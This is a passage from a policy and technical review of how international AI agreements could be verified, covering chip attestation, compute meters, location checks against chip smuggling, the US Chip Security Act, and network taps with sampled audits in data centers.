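This could well happen, but Daley does not document a case of the whole cycle. In the early 1960s, better seismic research had the opposite effect and helped Washington demand fewer inspections. The new seismic data came mostly from outside the Soviet Union and revealed little about Soviet weapons. The danger Daley describes seems greatest when a new tool extracts more from information the host has already handed over.

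### Code that gives only the agreed answer

Both sides can read a computer program before it runs and confirm that it releases only one result, whereas a human inspector cannot forget what he has seen. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers this a major advantage over the human inspections used in nuclear arms control. He describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which they inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization.

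This would partly achieve what Daley calls "filterability." He wants inspectors to be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and hosts to be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. It would also address Coe and Vaynman's central problem, because a program that released only a "yes" or "no" would give the other side little to exploit.

But both sides also have to know that the machine is running the program they read. Harack thinks confidential computing, which protects data and code inside a chip, is probably good enough for commercial models, though he would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. For more sensitive work, he proposes a data center that both sides guard. The host's machines would produce coded fingerprints of their work, and the shared center would later use these to check that the host had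 submitted genuine records. Harack expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

Even a perfect program would not resolve all of Daley's concerns. Many small answers can together reveal much more than any one of them, as researchers found when they reconstructed simulated objects from single-number X-ray measurements. A government could also combine the program's answers with satellite images, and people would still have to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable.

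### How chips differ from plutonium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many stress that AI is largely software, changes quickly and comes mainly from private companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips and nuclear material are both expensive, countable and dependent on a few suppliers, but chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect. Once someone has copied a model's weights, controlling the chips used to train it no longer gives control over the model.

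*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a broader objection. Arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and the paper finds no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they occur. Rules based on compute could still rely on physical measurements, such as chip counts or power use, but the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

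The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, so the IAEA has been able to use the same 8-kilogram threshold for decades. But the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If a training run needs 100,000 chips today and that number halves every year, it will need fewer than 10,000 within four years. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones.

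At known sites, inspectors could respond by checking more chips. With 20.2 million chips in the world, catching a 1,000-chip violation would take about 47,000 checks a year, still fewer than the IAEA's 165,000 items. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only about 15 percent. It looked only for large sites, so a determined government could probably find more.

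Models can also gain abilities by using more computing power after training, when they answer questions. A limit on training runs would not cover this, even if inspectors enforced it perfectly.

Companies replace AI chips after a few years, while plutonium remains usable for generations. This fast turnover could help inspectors, because new chips can include better monitoring features and hidden stocks will become outdated. Baker suggests storing retired chips under watch until they are obsolete, so that nobody can divert useful ones by pretending to destroy them.

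A chip that a company no longer wants may still be good enough for a cheater. If a hidden stock loses 10 percent of its chips to breakdowns each year while the number needed for a violation halves, then each year the stock becomes 1.8 times as large relative to the number needed (0.9 / 0.5). Aging therefore helps verifiers only if chips become useless faster than improvements in AI methods reduce the number needed.

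Governments may not want to wait for better chips to spread. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes moving nearly all AI chips into declared and monitored facilities, because today's chips have limited security features. According to the paper, the only other option for now would be to destroy the existing chips. Such an agreement could start without new chips but would be far more disruptive than Baker's plan.

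Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easier at sites owned by civilian firms with no security role. Many AI data centers belong to private companies, but Daley points out that the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Companies would also worry about inspections exposing their trade secrets to competitors.

The nuclear powers eased similar worries about competition in the nuclear industry by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. In 1998 the IAEA reported no substantiated case since 1970 of its inspectors disclosing confidential safeguards information. That is the agency's own account, but it suggests a neutral inspectorate can sometimes keep secrets. The CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust inspectors to do so.

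Companies and importing countries might also get something in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement," under which only countries that passed inspection could buy large quantities of advanced chips. This resembles the NPT's restrictions on nuclear exports. The agreement would work best while a few countries control the chip supply, and it offers less to a country that can make its own chips.

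Each nuclear superpower could remain a threat to the other, which gave both a reason to accept limits. If a government believed that winning the AI race would give it a permanent advantage, it would have much less reason to help a rival catch up. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the country that gives up arming receives better terms on other disputes, but it is hard to say what terms would satisfy a government that expected a permanent advantage.

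A large prize also means that cheating must be detected sooner. Their model assumes that a short period of cheating usually brings only modest progress, but a single training run might bring much more. Inspectors who discovered the run after developers had copied the weights could report the violation but not undo it, so Daley wants monitoring during the run.

Better technology cannot make rivals want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* observes that rivals must be open to some kind of deal before they can usefully discuss how to enforce it. Their attitude may change quickly, however. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* describes Vaynman's 2026 book, which argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible. Governments can rarely predict such openings, which is another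 reason to have inspection methods ready.

### What a chip agreement could borrow

Accounting and random checks carry over well. Baker describes a system with at least five layers of protection against the use of large numbers of chips at secret sites, including factory monitoring, satellite searches and tips from insiders. Three more would guard against tampering at known sites. How useful each layer is depends on the violation. For example, factory monitoring that began with the agreement would miss chips hidden earlier.

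The search for secret sites should begin with the first inspections, because a blind spot like the one in Iraq would become more serious each year as compute needs fell. Inspectors would need the right to visit suspicious sites and regular practice in using it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such "challenge inspections," but Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had ever taken place.

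Baker's advice to begin with a limited system is also sound, but governments would have to improve it much faster than they improved nuclear safeguards. The IAEA took 36 years to get from its first safeguards rules to the Additional Protocol. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halved each year, even a three-year delay in changing a threshold would leave it eight times too high. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to revise its technical limits at least once a year without asking every parliament to ratify the change.

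## 2023–2026: Verification features built into AI chips

Baker's plan for inspections assumed that each chip could keep a record of its work that the owner could not secretly change. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) worked out how such a record might be used to check compliance with rules on large training runs, such as a cap on total compute or a ban on certain training data.

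### Fingerprints of a training run

Developers split a large model's weights among many chips during training. Shavit's design would work as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) briefly stops the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also calculates a fingerprint of them, a short code that would change if the weights changed, and saves it where the owner cannot alter it.
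2. The owner keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order of use, and copies of the full weights at intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the owner has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Inspectors test it by repeating short stretches of the training on machines that both sides trust.

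If the copying followed a fixed schedule, the owner could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The trusted machines would also check the transcript against the rules, so the inspectors would not have to see the owner's data.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit's formula resembles Baker's but allows for chips that happened not to save a fingerprint. In simplified form, the number of chips to check each month is

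n ≈ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qM/N)

where p is the chance of catching the run, M is the number of chips it used that month, N is the total number of chips, and q is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one fingerprint. If chips save one every ten days on average, q is 1 − e^(−3), or about 0.95.

A run of 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act adds extra duties, would take about 3,800 Nvidia H100 chips one month. With 10 million chips in the world, a 90 percent chance of catching the run would require about 6,300 checks a month, or 77,000 a year. Shavit also considered chips three times as fast, which would let a cheater use a third as many and raise the number of checks needed to about 232,000 a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

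Shavit left the hardest step unsolved, because nobody had a proven way to detect a fake transcript that an owner might invent to appear to lead to the right weights. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods for proving who trained a model. The firmware also could not reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so Shavit expected to exempt some chips, and a cheater could exploit those exemptions. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed this approach as needing research and development.

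### Remote attestation

Remote attestation could reduce inspectors' work by letting a chip send a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip at the factory. When the machine starts, it takes fingerprints of its firmware and other software. A verifier sends the chip a new random number, and the chip returns the number and the fingerprints, signed with its key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old report.

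A valid report is evidence that a genuine machine started with approved software. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of that evidence depends on how well the chip protects its software, whether the list of approved software is current, and how much the verifier trusts the manufacturer. If the approved software will run any training job, the report does not reveal how large the job was. It also cannot reveal chips that the owner has hidden.

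Cloud companies already use attestation. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists it as a feature of the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. The program of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described a June talk by Nvidia on the challenge of attesting dozens of processors and network switches as one system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that engineers will soon be able to build on these commercial systems, but says the systems need more research before they can withstand a government that possesses the chips.

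### Confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps even a machine's administrators from reading data and code while a chip is using them. Harack considers it probably good enough for commercial models. Early versions on AI chips were limited to small jobs. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends this protection to a full rack of 72 AI chips and encrypts the traffic between them. VentureBeat called it the first system to do this for a whole rack, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported that it was in production. A training run on 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 such racks. Nvidia's June talk included a method for linking several protected machines, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still found a "substantial" gap between demonstrations and systems in regular use. One unsolved problem is how operators should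 respond to a security incident when they cannot look inside the protected area.

Arms control also changes who might attack the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers of confidential computing mainly guard against hostile software and rely on the cloud company to keep physical intruders out. In an arms control agreement, the party under suspicion has physical control of the machine, so verifiers would still need seals, cameras or inspections.

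### Meters and licenses

A compute meter would count the operations a chip performs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but engineers built them to find faults and improve performance, and the chip's firmware can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes these counters as the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against a determined cheater.

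Another proposal would scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each would count down an allowance of operations, then stop the part of the chip it controls until the owner obtained a new signed license. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. In a milder version, an expired license would cut the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance.

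A licensing body that had issued allowances for 10^24 operations in total would know that the licensed chips could not complete a run of 10^25, but not what they had calculated or whether the owner had added unlicensed chips. The owner would have to trust a body that could stop its chips by refusing to renew their licenses. As of April 2026, there were no working prototypes of these meters. By one estimate, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

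### Flexible secure modules

A meter would be of little use if the eventual agreement required safety tests instead of a compute limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general device called a flexHEG. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a separate guarantee processor, which would handle everything passing in or out. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

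The guarantee processors could combine their records to certify, for example, that developers had trained a model with fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the actual number. They could also show that no larger run had taken place on a particular set of chips. Governments could change the rules by updating the software, perhaps every three months, and could require several states to approve each change. Designers would then have less need to guess years ahead which rule a treaty would contain.

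A second processor that handles all of the chip's traffic still could not check compliance with some rules. If a model is searching for security flaws in software, for example, the processor cannot determine whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Engineers also do not yet know how much routing all traffic through the second processor would slow the chip.

Both sides would have to trust the processor's design and the factory that made it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Checking a processor this way would be much harder than checking the simple warhead detector that Kowitt and colleagues built.

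Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure. An early version could use a server's network card as the guarantee processor, protected by locks, seals and cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the more secure version, built into the AI chip itself, three to five years away.

### Tampering by companies and governments

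The protection a feature needs depends on who wants to defeat it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that companies would look mainly for software weaknesses, which existing security methods can largely address. A government could take chips apart in a specialist laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive, and inspectors could look for the damage afterward.

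Suppose a government has altered 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site. If inspectors examine 300 at random and always recognize an altered chip, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This is why Shavit combined remote reports with physical inspection.

Random checks offer less protection against a hidden change made during design or manufacturing, because every chip could contain it, and an inspector comparing them would then find no difference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as the more serious threat from governments. It is a particular problem when one party's companies design the chips.

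### Locating a chip by its reply time

Checking a chip's location is a much simpler task than checking its work. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a round trip between the server and the chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. A cautious verifier might assume that part of the route was by radio, which is faster, and use a limit of 1,500 kilometers.

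If a company in Malaysia has bought the chip and the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out mainland China, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 kilometers away. A 40-millisecond reply is compatible with any distance up to 4,000 kilometers. The chip could be in China, or it could be nearby on a busy network, so a slow reply is only a reason to investigate.

The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive early. The check depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, since anyone who copied the key could answer from somewhere else. A chip that stops answering attracts suspicion but does not reveal its location.

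Satellite navigation would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that its signals are easy to fake and do not reliably reach inside data centers. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think tank study, found that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration on Nvidia H100s.

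### A check for a rule that already exists

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so the rule came before the technology for checking where chips are. The Commerce Department enforces the controls using trade records, intelligence, tips and occasional visits to buyers. A chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales.

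*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2 percent of the estimated 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, and more than four times the largest violation in Baker's calculations. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, whom Tavenner interviewed, stresses that such estimates are uncertain because researchers have to infer the total from detected smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace some of the routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

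In October 2026 Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared five ways of checking a chip's location: visits, mailing chips in for inspection, video calls, inventory software, and electronic location methods such as the timed reply. They judged only visits and timed replies to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and visits never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. CSET recommends timed replies supplemented by a small number of visits, much as Shavit wanted inspectors to back up electronic logs. Feldgoise cautions that timed replies have serious limitations.

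One limitation is that a customer in China can use a chip over the internet while the chip stays in its approved location. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules on such remote access. The rules also require companies to get a license before exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that could show whether someone had diverted them. The department could choose timed replies, on-site audits or another method.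 Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not say they must be unannounced. An owner who knew the date could move or borrow chips before the inspectors arrived.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

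On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The House text is dated December 8, and Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported the next day that it included language from the Chip Security Act. Congress had not yet passed the bill. If it becomes law in December with the committee's deadline, the requirement could take effect as late as the end of 2027, five years after the export controls it is meant to enforce.

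Nvidia announced its own location software in December 2025 and said it had no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025). By May 2026, customers could use the software for free under the name Fleet Intelligence. It also monitors the chips' condition and uses cryptography to check that nobody has altered them.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software was monitoring more than 100,000 chips at the time, or about 0.5 percent of the estimated world total. When the software was optional, a smuggler could leave it off. Under the new requirement, chips missing from the system should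 attract attention.

Nvidia's view of the problem has changed too. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On December 3, 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that smuggling was happening. Over that period, Nvidia's willingness to check the location of chips changed much more than the technology needed to do it.

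### How long a new feature takes to spread

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says that verifying a chip's location by timing its replies needs only a firmware update, so companies could add this feature to many chips already in use. An update is enough because Nvidia had already built secret keys and protected firmware into those chips to serve cloud customers. A secure enclosure or a tamper-resistant meter would require new hardware, and old chips without it would remain in use for years.

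Suppose the world has K units of compute installed when manufacturers start putting a feature in every new chip. If installed compute grows by a factor g each year, the total after t years is K × g^t. At most K units lack the feature, so the share that has it is at least

1 − K / (K × g^t) = 1 − g^(−t)

If compute doubles every year, the share after two years is 1 − 2^(−2), or 75 percent. Other growth rates give these results:

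| Years after the first equipped chips | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 56% | 75% | 89% |
| 4 | 80% | 94% | 99% |

The formula assumes steady growth and no exceptions among manufacturers. It measures the share of computing power, so the share of chips could be quite different. If companies retire old chips while total computing power keeps growing at the same rate, the share of computing power rises faster.

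If engineers started developing the feature in January 2027 and needed between 18 months and four years, chips with the feature would make up 75 percent of AI compute sometime between mid-2030 and the start of 2033, assuming that compute doubles each year. A government that waited for a treaty before starting development would have to do without the feature for most of that time or stop older chips from running.

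Even if 75 percent of compute had verification features, the remaining quarter could equal all the compute in the world when the first equipped chips appeared. Those old chips would become more useful to a cheater each year as compute needs fell, so inspectors would still need to find and watch them.

Another reason to start early, according to Shavit, is that security features usually need several rounds of testing and repair before they can withstand attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that governments can require a feature in nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies make them. If production spreads to more countries while a feature is being developed, the finished feature may reach a smaller share of new chips.

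### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia has summed up its objections to built-in controls as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. In May 2025, Tech Policy Press published a different criticism, that the bill did not match how companies build, deploy and move chips.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it has nothing to do with disabling chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, claims that the bill forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring features that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) A company could apparently still add such a feature voluntarily.

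A timed reply also reveals little, since it shows a chip's maximum distance from a server without exposing the data on the chip. Nvidia offers location software and now requires some customers to use it, which weakens the case that location checks are inherently unsafe. The company still has a reasonable concern that a badly designed feature could give attackers a new way in.

These replies are less convincing in Beijing. Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities." They had some reason to be suspicious. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that American authorities secretly put trackers in selected shipments they thought might be bound for China. The trackers were not built into the chips, but the incident showed that Washington was willing to track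 hardware without telling the buyer.

China cannot conclude that a chip has no kill switch just because American law does not require one. Nvidia signs the firmware for its chips, so Chinese officials might also worry that a later update would add one. To rule this out, their own engineers would need to examine the design, the firmware and samples of the finished chips. This is the certification problem that delayed the X-ray machine at Votkinsk.

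### From export controls to a mutual agreement

Under the export controls, the United States writes the rule, an American company supplies the verification feature, and American officials decide how to respond to violations. A mutual agreement would require American data centers to accept the same checks, and China would have to be able to trust the results.

Petrie and colleagues think security features built into chips for other purposes could later help verify an international agreement. Companies already want to protect their models from theft, and export controls could create further demand for secure chips. If governments later agreed to limit AI development, they could begin with whatever features were in use, despite their flaws. Engineers from each side would review the design documents and source code, and take sample components apart. An international body could then oversee the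 development and production of a replacement that both sides had approved. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also considers redundant designs. For example, each government might supply its own guarantee processor, and a result would count only if both processors produced it.

Joint development would add to the lead time. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed their warhead instrument jointly for similar reasons, and it was not ready to demonstrate until thirteen years after the study began. Chip companies work faster, but they have never had to convince two rival governments that a modern processor has no hidden functions.

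The export controls could also reduce the number of chips that carry the features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a mathematical model in which very strict controls encourage the rival country to build its own chip industry. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei has allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Features in Nvidia's products would not cover those chips. If a third of new compute came from manufacturers that refused to install a feature, the share of all compute with that feature would approach two thirds over time but never exceed it.

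Location checks would probably contribute little to a limit on training, which depends more on what chips do than on which country they are in. The secret keys, protected firmware and attestation software that the checks rely on would be more useful. China might accept these features as a temporary measure if it could inspect them and if American companies used them under the same conditions. The US government could prepare by requiring them in some of its own data centers. Petrie and colleagues suggest adding them to the security standards for chips that governments buy, which would give American officials experience of being inspected before they asked another country to accept inspection.

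## 2024–2026: Verification equipment added to existing data centers

Verification features built into new chips take years to spread, and a rival government may never trust them. Some researchers have therefore turned to equipment that technicians could install around the AI chips already in data centers.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, gives practical reasons for monitoring chips from outside instead of adding features to them. Adding features might require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, which guard their designs closely, and nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A monitoring device outside the chip can be much simpler, so the two sides could make it together in a less advanced factory. Harack and colleagues think engineers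 might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a design in which the two sides never have to trust the same chip. Each side processes the evidence on computers it trusts, and the system releases a result only if the computers agree. The few parts that both sides rely on are optical components without electronics, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. The design avoids shared electronics partly because, after three decades of work on warhead detectors, researchers still have no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

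Cankaya's draft leaves open which rules the system would check. Its examples include approving AI models before anyone uses them and banning uses such as fraud or help with biological weapons. The system would record enough about each piece of AI work to check compliance with rules that governments have not yet written, and inspectors could later run old records through new software. But the prover would have to keep a record that reveals far more than a count of its chips would.

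### From network traffic to an agreed answer

In a data center that answers questions for customers, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Technicians arrange the cables so that everything entering or leaving the computers passes through a few monitored links.
2. A device on each link cleans the traffic. Every packet of data has some fields that the sender can fill in freely, where the prover could hide messages. The device overwrites these with random numbers and evens out the timing.
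3. A network tap calculates fingerprints of the packets' contents and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier.
4. The prover keeps the original data, along with a list of which fingerprints belong to which piece of work. If it changes the data later, the fingerprints will no longer match.
5. The verifier picks a random sample of fingerprints. The prover sends the matching data, the AI model and its settings to a secure facility.
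6. Computers in the facility check the data against the fingerprints, run the work again and compare the output with the record. They also check whether the work followed the rules.
7. The facility releases only an agreed answer, such as "pass."

If one side alone chose the random numbers in the second step, it could use them to send a message. Each side therefore picks a number and sends the other a fingerprint of it. They reveal and combine their numbers only after exchanging fingerprints, so neither can control the result.

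The tap handles the prover's secrets but has to satisfy the verifier, so the prover must be sure that only fingerprints get out. A splitter, made by fusing glass fibers together, gives the prover an exact copy of the light leaving the tap. The prover calculates the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with the tap's output. Since the light could still carry a hidden signal in its timing or wavelength, the prover's equipment converts it into an electrical signal and then into new light before sending it on. The prover could alter the fingerprints on the way, so a second splitter sends a copy back to the verifier's tap.

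Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) worked out the design of the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They would install it just inside the point where the data center removes the encryption used on the outside network. They expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Companies already sell equipment that copies traffic at high speed. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, for example, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and time-stamp trading data. Unlike an exchange's equipment, however, the tap has to be designed on the assumption that a foreign intelligence agency built part of it.

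A tap at the entrance makes it hard to take out the results of undeclared work inside the building, though it does not stop the work itself. Cankaya thinks defenders could realistically hold hidden channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line, below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years, while a ten-page document of 30,000 characters would take four minutes. The tap would therefore be much better at preventing a government from secretly training a model for use elsewhere than at stopping it from asking a forbidden model a few valuable questions.

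### Where to run the work again

Harack proposed a jointly guarded data center, which would need only one set of inspectors. But the parties would have to agree on where to put it and what would happen to it if the host country left the agreement.

Cankaya would instead put a small audit room, perhaps with only three racks of servers, inside each of the prover's data centers. The prover's secrets would then never leave its buildings, even in encrypted form, but there would be many more rooms to protect. Each audit room would also need stricter protection than the rest of the building, because the verifier's programmable computers would work directly on the prover's models and customer data, and a leak of a few bits might matter.

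Each room would contain groups of computers trusted by the prover, the verifier and a third party, with hardware and software from separate sources. If one group gave a different answer, no output would be released and an investigation would begin. Withholding the output can still leak information, because a rigged computer could deliberately disagree when some secret fact was true, giving the verifier one bit each time. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

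Rerunning a large AI model requires powerful chips, which neither side can fully check. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple computer in charge of each fast one. The small computer gives the fast computer the inputs but withholds the output the prover claimed, so a rigged chip could not fake a matching result.

### Making two runs match

Two runs of the same model can produce slightly different numbers even when no one is cheating, because computers round as they calculate. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits can add 0.4 to 100 twice and still have 100, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add huge quantities of numbers in an order that depends on how they divide the work. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one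 the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too.

One solution is to repeat the additions in the original order. To make this possible, the prover has to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the calculations of Qwen3 4B, a small language model, in software. Trusted machines could therefore check the work without having the same chips, though the software is not yet efficient.

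Another solution is to allow small differences. A method called DiFR passes the recorded text through the declared model and tests statistically whether that model is likely to have produced it. This is quicker than regenerating the text and can reveal that the operator used a cheaper, less precise version of the model. But any tolerance for error leaves the prover some room to hide information in its choice of words. At a May workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes several causes of mismatched runs.

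One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that repeating computations exactly would force data centers to freeze all their software, since any update could change the results. Cankaya replied that common software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it. Shavit's plan to repeat short stretches of training from saved copies would avoid rerunning it from the start, but even a short stretch of a large run might need a great many trusted chips. Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

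### Three hundred checks

Nobody could afford to repeat all of a data center's work, so inspectors would check a random sample, as in nuclear safeguards. Suppose 1 percent of the work is undeclared, and the prover has disguised it by spreading false records evenly among the true ones. With 300 checks, the chance of catching it is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951

or about 95 percent. The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data center. If the prover did all its undeclared work in one night, though, the verifier would need to be sure of sampling that night's records.

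One percent of a data center with 200,000 chips is 2,000 chips, which by Shavit's figures could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about two months. But if inspectors made 300 checks every day, the prover would have to escape detection about 60 days in a row to finish the run. A prover that used only 0.1 percent of the center would have a 26 percent chance of being caught on the first day and 95 percent within ten days.

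These figures assume that inspectors recognize every false record they examine. If they recognized only half, the chance of catching the 1 percent violation with 300 checks would fall to about 78 percent. If undeclared work produced no traffic at the tap, inspectors would have no record of it to sample.

False alarms may be a harder problem. If a technical fault spoiled one honest record in a thousand, 300 checks a day would produce about 110 false alarms a year at each data center. A prover that falsified another 0.1 percent of its records would only double the number of alarms, and might blame the equipment. Readers of Cankaya's draft expected the problem to be worst where AI software judges whether someone has used a model for a forbidden purpose, because such judgments are less exact than comparing numbers. Cankaya wants engineers to find the usual causes of false alarms before an agreement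 starts, and the parties to settle in advance how an investigation would proceed, but the draft does not propose a procedure.

Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical. With such a proof, the prover's own computers could show that a declared model had produced a given output without revealing the model's weights, so no verifier's machine would have to handle them. These proofs take much longer than the original work. In one test, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, three chips, a trivial number in a large data center, could produce more than 300 proofs a day. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips. However, today's proofs do not exactly reproduce how AI chips round numbers, and doing so remains an open research problem.

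### Power, memory and locked doors

The audit confirms that declared work happened as described. Compute accounting checks whether the chips also had time for undeclared work. The data center adds up its verified work and compares the total with what its chips could have done in the same period. If too little capacity remains for a violation, the verifier does not need to investigate further.

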